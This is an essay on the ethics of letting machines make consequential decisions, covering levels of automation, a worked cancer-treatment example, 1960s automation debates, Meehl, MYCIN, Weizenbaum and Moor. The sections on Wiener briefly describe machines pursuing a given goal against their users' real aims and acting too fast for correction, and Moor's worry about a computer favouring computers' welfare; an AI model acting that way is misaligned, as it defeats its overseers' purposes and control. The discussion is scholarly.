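# Machines making consequential decisions: how the debate moved from economics to ethics

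## What it means for a machine to decide or to advise

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Much of the argument about it has concerned jobs, output and cost. Another argument is about whether machines should have a part in decisions that affect a person's life, health or liberty, and if so, whether they should decide alone or only advise a person who decides. Those who have taken part in it include philosophers, psychologists and researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines.

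Suppose a cancer patient can have either of two treatments. Treatment A offers the better chance of survival but does lasting harm, while Treatment B offers a somewhat worse chance without that harm. Who should choose? The patient could choose, or the oncologist, or the two together, or a computer program that compares the patient's records with those of thousands of earlier patients. The program is an advisor if it recommends a treatment and a person keeps the authority to choose, and a sole decision-maker if its choice takes effect without a person approving it for that patient.

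### Ability and power

One objection to this debate is that computers cannot decide anything, or can decide only as a tossed coin decides who bats first. The philosopher James Moor (1979) answered this objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* by separating two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is only to select a course of action, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and selecting one because of how they compare.

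A coin decides only in the narrow sense. Moor's example of a machine that decides in a fuller sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that weighted features of the board. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusted the weights well enough to beat a champion. Moor saw no good reason not to call this deciding. He also didn't think deciding has to be conscious, since people choose their clothes and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

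Moor argued that a computer can be a decision-maker even when people use it to make decisions, just as a president is one even though voters use the president to make decisions. Moor thought the objection that only the computer's users decide confused the ability to decide with the power to decide, which comes from holding a position of authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to. Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

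A program can have either ability or power without the other. It may compare cancer treatments better than any oncologist in the hospital but have no power, because nobody has to read its output. In a randomised clinical trial, a computer assigns each consenting patient to a treatment by chance. It has power over what happens to the patient, but it decides only in the narrow sense. Evidence that a program is accurate bears on its ability, but whether to give it power is a separate question. Even Moor, who was willing to delegate a great deal to computers, would not have let them choose basic goals and values.

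### Levels and stages

Power also comes in degrees, and the usual way of describing them comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Their original table ran to three pages, but most later writers use the ten-line version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Applied to the cancer patient, the shorter version runs roughly as follows.

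| Level | What the machine does | In the cancer case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Oncologist and patient find the options and choose |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The program lists every suitable treatment |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It leaves A and B |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends A |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It orders A once the oncologist signs |
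| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It orders A at noon tomorrow unless the oncologist cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | It orders A and notifies the oncologist |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | It orders A; the oncologist must enquire |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | It orders A and may or may not send a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to any person | It orders A, and no one has a say |

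At levels 2 to 5, the program acts as an advisor, though a weak one at level 2, where it only lists options. At levels 7 to 10, it is the sole decision-maker.

Level 6 lies in between. The oncologist can still stop treatment A, much as someone taking advice can reject it. But A goes ahead if she does nothing. She may do nothing because she agrees, because she is busy with another patient, or because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cues, or the lack of them, despite contrary evidence. The hospital's records would look the same in all three cases. Strictly, the program alone decides whenever the deadline passes without a reply, since no one approved the choice. The veto's value depends on what the oncologist knows at the start of the time allowed for a reply. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, therefore included among the design requirements that a person who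 may have to intervene has enough information at that moment.

A single number for a whole system leaves out a lot, because treating a patient involves several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. For the cancer patient, these would be collecting the scans and laboratory results, estimating the chance of survival under A and under B, choosing between the two, and ordering the drugs or booking the operating theatre. Each stage can have its own level. A program might read scans at level 10, with no one checking, but only suggest a treatment, at level 4. The researchers meant the scheme to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

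Designers do not always follow that advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their outputs, describes many tools that automate the whole analysis and leave people only to agree or disagree with a recommendation. Studies of those tools therefore covered only levels 4 and 5. Even at level 4, their findings conflicted on whether expert users showed automation bias, so the level defines who has the authority to choose but does not predict how people will use it.

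In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called the ten levels "mind-limiting" because a single scale from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. He proposed two separate scales and urged designers to aim high on both. This seems right for most of what a cancer program does, since it could automate every calculation and still leave the oncologist and patient better able to choose than before. His proposal helps less with the question of whether treatment A begins without anyone's approval, and the old scale still works for that.

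### Economic questions and moral ones

A hospital that buys such a program faces both economic and moral questions. The economic questions include who loses work or does different work for different pay, how much of the oncologists' time the program saves, and whether that saving covers its price. The moral questions include who may decide for the patient, who is responsible if the treatment does harm, and whose values determine what counts as the better result. Answering one set of questions does not settle the other, since a program could eliminate no jobs and still override what patients want.

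Moor feared that economic incentives would pressure people not to ask whether a computer was competent to decide, or why it would decide better than a person.

One person can make a decision that another person's values shape, and Dignum treats "Who takes the decision?" and "Who sets the values?" as separate design problems. In one dilemma from *Responsible Autonomy*, a machine that dispenses medicine has too little for two patients and must choose between them. Its designers could hand the choice to a person, arrange the supply to prevent the shortage, build moral reasoning into the machine, or have it choose at random. Each option still raises the question of values, since even a random choice assumes that the two patients have equal claims.

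Writers on who answers for harm use the word "responsibility" in conflicting ways. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible. Dignum reserves "accountability" for answerability, blame and liability, and uses "responsibility" for being in charge or being the cause, so a learning algorithm can be responsible without being accountable. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that an algorithm cannot bear responsibility at all, because it is not autonomous, voluntary or conscious. Much of this disagreement is verbal, since on all three accounts a machine can cause harm without being blameworthy for it.

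It is hard to identify who is responsible for a decision made with an algorithm's help. Bellenguez and colleagues distinguish the decision-maker, who has the power to choose and uses the algorithm, from the analyst, who designs it. The decision-maker knows the exceptions and awkward cases from experience, but much of that knowledge can't be written as rules, and the analyst has to set the rules long before any particular case comes up. As a result, neither takes responsibility for some problems, because each assumes they are the other's.

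The analyst's choices also reflect values, perhaps without anyone noticing. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that when a company asks for the "best" delivery routes, analysts usually minimise distance or time, the standard measures, and rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. For an oncology program, the standard measure is the survival rate.

### The two treatments in numbers

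The following figures are invented. Under treatment A, 70% of patients survive, all with the lasting harm. Under treatment B, 62% survive, without it. Give a healthy life the value 1 and death the value 0, and let *q* stand for the value of a life with the harm, so that *q* = 0.9 means that such a life is worth nine tenths of a healthy one. The average value of each treatment is its chance of survival multiplied by the value of the life that follows:

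- Treatment A: 0.70 × *q*
- Treatment B: 0.62 × 1 = 0.62

A is better only when 0.70 × *q* is greater than 0.62, which means *q* must exceed about 0.89. Out of 100 patients, A saves eight more than B, but all 70 of its survivors live with the harm. If the harm reduces the value of each of those lives by more than about 11%, the total loss outweighs the eight lives gained.

Two oncologists, or two programs, could therefore agree on every medical fact and recommend opposite treatments. Treatment A scores 0.665 and wins if *q* is 0.95, but scores 0.56 and loses if *q* is 0.80. The choice of *q* is a value judgement, which facts alone do not settle. Ranking treatments by survival alone also involves this judgement, since it gives the same ranking as setting *q* to 1. The formula itself reflects a value judgement too, because it trades a gain in the chance of survival against quality of life at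 a fixed rate, and a patient might reasonably refuse to think that way.

Patients with cancer of the larynx face a choice like this. Surgery takes away their natural voice, while radiation preserves normal or nearly normal speech but has a lower survival rate, 30 to 40% at three years. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 of them firefighters and the rest managers and executives, and calculated that about a fifth would choose radiation to keep their voices. The sample was small and no one in it had the disease, but a program that recommended surgery to all of them would have been wrong for about one in five, however accurate its survival estimates.

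Researchers measure *q* by several methods. On a rating scale, people mark where a condition falls between death and full health. In a time trade-off, they say how many healthy years they would accept in place of a longer period with the condition. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. These methods give different results. For a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* gives averages of 0.64 on the rating scale, 0.79 in the time trade-off and 0.86 in the standard gamble. If the lasting harm in the invented example were a colostomy, all three averages would favour B, though the highest standard-gamble value in the review, 0.91, would favour A. If B saved only 52% of patients, the threshold would drop to about 0.74, and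 the choice of treatment would depend on the method, because the rating scale would still favour B while the other two would favour A.

The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports that people with a colostomy valued life with one more highly than people without one did. Health economists multiply such values by years of life to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost, so a calculation that looks purely economic already includes a judgement about whose values to use. Miles, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, found a similar pattern among 641 patients and 204 people without cancer. Those who had never had a stoma (a surgical opening such as a colostomy) cared more about avoiding one, while all the groups put the same high value on reducing the risk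 that the cancer would return. It isn't obvious which group a program should follow. People who live with a stoma know what it is like, but they have adapted to it, and the patient who must choose has not.

Leaving a decision to clinicians does not guarantee that the patient's values count. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* found that 20% of patients would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, whereas 46% of care providers thought that their patients would. The difference was reversed for early rectal cancer. *Patients’ perspectives and the perceptions of healthcare providers*, based on 19 interviews, found that patients were more willing than providers to accept a greater risk from the cancer to avoid a stoma. That study is small and compares the two groups' own priorities, not providers' guesses about patients. Still, no simple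 correction, such as always giving more weight to survival, would fix both problems.

A program with a fixed *q* applies it to every patient in every hospital that uses it, while clinicians at least differ from one another. A program can also ask each patient for a value of *q* and calculate from that. Where the value enters depends on the level of automation. At level 2, a program can list both treatments with their survival rates and harms, and the patient can weigh them without putting a number on *q*. At level 4, the program has to rank the treatments, so it needs a value of *q*, and an oncologist who sees only "treatment A" cannot tell whose value the program used.

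## Automation as an economic question, 1945 to the 1960s

The word "automation", as applied to factory work, spread from Ford. According to *Against Automation*, a chapter of Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work*, this use dates from 1947, when Delmar Harder, the company's vice president of manufacturing, set up an Automation Department. Its engineers redesigned production so that materials moved from one process to the next without labourers to load and unload the machines. The obvious questions were how many labourers a factory would still need and how much more it could produce.

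### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described a factory run by a computer in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The computer would take readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments, operate the valves, clutches and tools, and use further readings to correct its errors. Wiener thought computers would take over routine office work as readily as manual work. He expected that corner groceries and garages would not be automated, because their work was too varied or too small in scale to repay the cost.

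Wiener argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He expected the new machines to take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if a major war broke out.

The automatic factory came much more slowly. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program Moor later used as an example, explained why in comments on another of Wiener's papers. Samuel (1981) wrote that hardly anyone in the early 1950s had understood how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world, where even menial factory tasks depend on vision. Computers had advanced fastest in storing and processing information. Samuel thought they would have displaced more office workers than factory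 workers if a growing economy had not needed so much data processing.

By 1964 an "automation panic", as the historian Andrew Meade McGee calls it in *Confronting Automation*, had taken hold in the United States. That March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum. It described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", but was mostly about cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

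The committee started from the fact that most people need a job to get an income. If machines produced almost everything with very little labour, people would lose the wages they needed to buy what the machines made, and factories would sit idle while people lived in poverty. As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, and said that a machine might cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure. It did not expect private business to create a significant number of jobs in the coming years, and it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

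Congress set up its own inquiry that August, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that its job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It reasoned that a technological revolution should have shown up in output per hour, which had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947, or 2.5% without agriculture. The commission concluded that growth had accelerated, but without a sharp break from the past.

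It explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. The unemployment rate falls only when

growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − decline in average hours worked.

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." In its view, new machines help determine which people lose their jobs, while total demand for goods and services mostly determines how many are out of work and for how long.

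Events favoured the commission. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% when the report came out in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The Ad Hoc Committee, which had already argued that military spending hid the true extent of unemployment, could have credited the Vietnam War, but employment kept growing long after the war, rising from about 69 million people in 1964 to about 137 million in 2000. Unemployment reached 9% in 1975, but by then output per hour was growing more slowly than before, the opposite of what the committee's theory implies. The public mostly blamed the troubles of the 1970s and 1980s on Japanese imports, according to *Automation Anxiety* in The Wilson Quarterly. The fear of machines returned in 2013 with a forecast that 47% of American jobs were at risk, and the evidence on jobs is still mixed.

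The Ad Hoc Committee was closer to the truth about who would suffer. The commission itself reported that employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% in seven years, and that farm machinery had pushed many Black workers into cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have taken. Although the commission's forecast was the opposite of the committee's, it recommended rather similar remedies, including that the government act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income.

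The economic debate always had a moral side. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does." The moral concern was what a society owes to people whose work it no longer needs. Few people in the jobs debate took up the separate question of whether a machine should make decisions about a patient or a prisoner.

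### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers had the more practical problem of deciding which parts of a system to automate. The best-known early answer is a list comparing what people and machines of the time did well. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published it in 1951 in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on air traffic control.

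| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
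| Reasoning inductively | Handling many different operations at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list led to a method in which designers break a job into functions and give each one to people or machines, depending on which perform it better. This was a sensible way to design a radar room, and it at least made designers ask what people were good at before replacing them. The entries are now dated, because programs can recognise patterns in medical images and recall more text than any person could.

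Nehemiah Jordan argued in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963 that comparing a person with a machine tends to favor the machine. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's task in terms that also fit a machine, and anyone who can do that can usually build a machine for the task. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary instead.

The list also covers only ability, in Moor's sense, not power. If a program estimated survival under treatments A and B better than an oncologist does, Fitts's method would assign the estimating to the program. The method could not settle who should have the authority to choose, who answers for a bad result, or what value of *q* to put on a life with lasting harm. Those questions would all have to fall under "exercising judgement", which the list includes as one more skill that a machine might some day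 acquire.

### The case for letting a formula decide

Three years after Fitts's list appeared, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave reason to doubt that people were better even at judgement, at least where judgement means prediction. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the same facts into a forecast, for instance by weighting and adding them. A clerk with a table can apply such a rule without a computer.

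Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on what he counted, that had compared statistical predictions with those of clinicians. They covered outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and offending on parole. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. In one study, Theodore Sarbin predicted the grades of university freshmen from two facts, their rank in their school class and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors who had both facts, plus further tests and an interview with each student, did no better.

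Meehl, who practised psychotherapy himself, thought clinicians could still be useful. They might notice things that no questionnaire records, and someone could then add their observations to the formula. He also granted that a person can sometimes see that a formula doesn't apply. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to ignore the formula. But clinicians too often think they have found such an exception. If overruling the formula improved predictions on balance, clinicians with extra information should have beaten it, and they mostly didn't.

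In 2000, a larger study, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against these methods than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview information.

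Many of those comparisons were close to ties, but even then the formula is the better choice because it costs less. Meehl thought this was an ethical point as well. In a 1986 article looking back on the book, he called it unsound ethical practice to forecast something important about a patient or a criminal by the less accurate method while charging ten times as much. Anyone who wants a person to have the last word has to answer the objection that some patients' health will suffer if the person's corrections make predictions worse on average.

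The argument is strong for prediction, but it can settle a decision only when everyone agrees on the goal. A parole board that wants only to minimise reoffending could follow the more accurate forecast. An oncologist with perfect forecasts for A and B would still need to know how much the patient minds the harm. None of the 136 studies could show that a formula weighs that harm correctly, because they compared predictions with later events, which cannot show what the patient ought to have wanted.

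### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener began to worry about machines making decisions soon after he began to worry about them taking jobs. The 1954 edition of his book quotes a December 1948 review from *Le Monde* in which the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine that would run a state by predicting how its people would behave. Wiener thought such a machine was less dangerous than the people who might use it to control everyone else. He also warned that a person who lets a machine choose between good and evil remains responsible for the choice.

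Wiener gave the full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), ten years after the book first appeared. He began by attacking the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them, using tactics those people had not foreseen.

1. A machine may work much faster than people can understand what it is doing, even if they could understand it given enough time.
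2. People can always criticise the machine in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." A driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall.
3. An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up, because the nerves no longer report where the legs are.
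4. Meanwhile the machine pursues the goal it was given, which may differ from the goal its users have. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival.
5. So if people can't step in once the machine has started, they must be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

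In Wiener's argument, a machine is dangerous when it has the wrong goal and acts too fast for people to correct it. Speed does no harm if the goal is right. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) equates Wiener's point about purpose with what AI researchers now call the value alignment problem.

Wiener emphasized the machine's speed, but his bottle factory example suggests that slow feedback is just as dangerous. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns of the problem six months too late, however fast the machinery runs. A cancer program that ranks treatments by survival alone would pose a similar danger. An oncologist has days to question any single recommendation, but the lasting harm might take years to show up in the records, and by then the program could have advised thousands of patients.

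Samuel replied in *Science* four months later that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or are derived from them by the programmer's rules. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he wrote, only what has been put into a machine comes out. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

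Samuel's reply works against the idea that computers will mysteriously develop desires of their own, but Wiener's examples don't depend on that idea. The factory owner asked for maximum production and got it. Trouble can start with Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, since a program told to maximise survival will favour surgery over preserving a patient's voice, even though nobody intended that. Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample of a kind. He wrote the rules by which it adjusted its weights, so in one sense everything in it came from him, but he didn't foresee the play that beat him. A person can be the source of a machine's behaviour without being able to predict it or stop it in time.

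Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about blame than they seemed to. Wiener told his interviewer in 1964 that if people let machines outsmart them, "that will be suicide", not murder by the machine. They differed over control. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported Samuel's view that people would have to understand more in order to build cleverer machines, and that their control would grow with their understanding. That was reasonable when programmers wrote every rule, but it is much less true of present-day systems, which developers train on examples and can run without knowing in detail how they reach their answers. In 1981 Samuel still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and he was mostly right about the computers of those two decades.

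Burck listed three fears about computers: that they would destroy jobs, that they would become more intelligent than people, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. On the last, he discussed a recent warning in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that a computer's neat answers would tempt people to skip value judgements. For example, people might use a program to route a new highway from physical measurements, without considering how ugly the result would be. Burck thought competition would protect against this, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter rivals. That may be true of a company that loses money by its mistakes, but competition does little to protect patients or prisoners, who are harmed by bad decisions and usually can't go elsewhere.

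## The first arguments over which decisions computers should make, 1976 to 1999

By the mid-1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University had built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history by its developers, they had first planned a program that would check doctors' prescriptions and warn of bad ones. That program would first have needed expert knowledge of antibiotics, so they built one that recommended treatments instead.

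MYCIN used more than 200 rules of the form "if A and B are true, there is evidence for C". To find out which bacterium was causing an infection, it worked backwards from rules that could settle the question to the facts those rules required, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing, such as laboratory results. A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had used.

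The task was hard because doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. A combination of drugs covers more of the possible bacteria than a single drug, but it exposes the patient to more side effects.

In the first formal test, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and approved just under 75% of it. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the developers' doubts about this figure. The figure seemed low for an expert, but nobody knew how often experts would approve of one another's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. A second test, in which five of the ten reviewers came from outside Stanford, again gave about 75%.

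Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a test that dealt with both problems. They collected prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis from MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

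| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (out of 10) in which most reviewers accepted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Five Stanford specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. With so small a gap and only ten cases, the result shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. It also shows how much specialists disagree. In the three cases where MYCIN's prescription lacked majority approval, it was for penicillin alone, and the reviewers who objected generally wanted a combination of drugs.

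Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. The program had shown that it could make decisions, but it was never given the power to make them. The National Academies later described it as a classic "although not actively used".

### Weizenbaum: right answers on the wrong grounds

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a question that no test of this kind could answer. In the 1960s he had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and some adults confided in it as if it were a person. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he asked what people ought to let computers do, regardless of what computers might be able to do.

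In a passage that Moor quotes at length, Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He still thought nobody should give computers such tasks, because they would reach their decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum's reason was that a computer is an outsider to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture. A human judge knows from experience what it is to be afraid or ashamed, or to lose years of one's life. A computer might store any number of facts about these things, but it would not have learned them by living a human life, so he thought its grounds for a decision could not suit the situation. Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* also describes his distinction between deciding, a calculation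 that someone can eventually program, and choosing, which takes judgement and can draw on emotion.

He also compared computers' decisions to very sophisticated coin tosses, which helps explain why a correct verdict might not be enough. Suppose a jury acquits an innocent woman by tossing a coin. The verdict is right, but the jurors have still wronged her, because she was entitled to have them consider her case. A computer, unlike a coin, would use the evidence, so its verdicts would be more accurate. But she may also be entitled to a judge who can understand what a conviction would mean to her, and greater accuracy would not give a computer that understanding.

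According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, H. S. Thompson later argued that a computer should not judge people unless it could recognise that it shared in their humanity. Otherwise, Thompson argued, it would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions.

Weizenbaum worried about society as well as defendants. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had strengthened older pressures on people to see themselves in "mechanistic" terms. If he was right, replacing judges with computers might teach everyone else to think of a person as something to calculate.

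### Moor's reply

Moor thought that Weizenbaum had tried to settle by argument a question that only evidence could settle, namely how well computers can perform intellectual tasks. For most tasks, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match human beings. He made the same objection to enthusiasts such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". Moor answered with the example of DENDRAL, a chemistry program that identified some families of molecules as well as the best human experts but was a novice or worse at most other chemistry.

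The evidence needed to judge a decision maker depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so after enough bets the record shows whether the bettor is any good, and it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. Grading has fuzzier standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so anyone evaluating them has to look at the professor's reasons. Moor thought MYCIN's advice was closer to grading, since experts disagreed about some of the right answers, and that its explanations gave doctors a way to check it.

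He applied this to Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist, who both work with fuzzy standards. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, which would give people good evidence that it was competent. It could be competent even as an outsider if it was well informed, just as it may be very good at decisions about bacterial infections without ever having one.

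This answer is convincing about bacteria but less so about judges, because it treats a justification only as evidence of competence. Weizenbaum, and more clearly Thompson, thought a defendant is owed something beyond competence. The answer also has a practical problem when applied to programs trained on examples, which can produce a persuasive justification that has little to do with how they reached a decision. MYCIN didn't have this problem because its explanations consisted of the rules that had produced its advice.

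Moor also demanded evidence from people who trusted computers too readily. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer had only listed the 20% with the least seniority. He thought "the computer says so" should not count as a reason until someone has rigorously tested what the computer can do.

Competence alone does not determine which decisions computers should make, so Moor also examined three rules that people might want to adopt and rejected them all.

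| Computers should never make decisions that... | Why the rule is tempting | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| people want to make | People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion | A computer might be so much better at diagnosis and treatment that it saved many lives |
| people make more competently | Nobody wants the less competent party to make a life-or-death medical decision | Some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence |
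| people cannot override | Science fiction has many computers that take control and enslave people | If computers drove cars far more safely, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better to prevent people from taking over |

In each counterexample, breaking the rule has much better consequences than keeping it, which is enough to show that none of the rules is absolute. But the first example does not justify letting a computer decide alone. If a computer is better at diagnosis, patients can get most of the benefit from a program that only advises, as long as doctors follow good advice. Moor would also have needed something like Meehl's evidence that experts too often overrule a good formula.

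Moor thought people should use a computer to make decisions whenever that serves their goals and values better. He concluded that computers should never decide what those basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. People judge every other decision by its effect on things like human life, happiness and the relief of suffering, and they have nothing more basic by which to judge a change in those values. A computer with the power to change them might put the welfare of computers above that of people. Moor thought this prohibition would not restrict computers much, because people rarely reconsider their basic goals.

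### Can people keep values out of a computer's decisions?

Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that it isn't possible to stop computers from choosing values, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computers' decisions.

Whether to give penicillin alone or with a second drug depends partly on how a doctor weighs the risk of missing a bacterium against the risk of harming the patient with an unnecessary drug. That is a value judgement, and any program that recommends antibiotics, as MYCIN did, has to include it in some form.

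Values can also enter a program through details that look purely technical. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in a paper on bias reprinted in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007), describe the computer systems travel agents used to book flights in the 1980s. Two of these systems, owned by American Airlines and United Airlines, ranked a journey higher if one airline flew every leg. For a trip from Phoenix to London, they therefore ranked the British airline's flight from New York below American's, even though both meant changing planes. Travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so a small difference in ranking could decide whether a competitor survived.

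Moor could reply that a program that contains a value has not chosen it. The airlines' programmers chose the ranking, and MYCIN's developers and medical experts chose its rules. This reply is good for programs whose rules people write by hand, but weaker for programs that learn. A cancer program that learned from the treatments thousands of oncologists had ordered would pick up a trade-off between survival and lasting harm that no one had set and perhaps no one could state.

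Moor also barred computers from setting priorities among basic goals, and this wording causes a further problem. Survival and freedom from suffering are both on his list of basic goals, or close to it, so a program that ranks treatment A above treatment B sets a priority between those goals. If his ban covers such cases, it restricts computers a great deal, contrary to what he thought. If it covers only the goals in the abstract, it leaves out most of the value judgements that affect patients. So Johnson is right that a simple ban will not work. People can still find out which values a program applies and decide whether to accept them. Moor would have agreed, since he thought people have a continuing responsibility to ask why a computer should make a given decision.

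### How advice can become a decision

By the early 1990s, some intensive care machines monitored patients and adjusted their drug doses without waiting for anyone's approval, for instance to control blood pressure after heart surgery. In *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), Friedman and Kahn asked whether such a machine could be even partly to blame for giving a patient the wrong drug.

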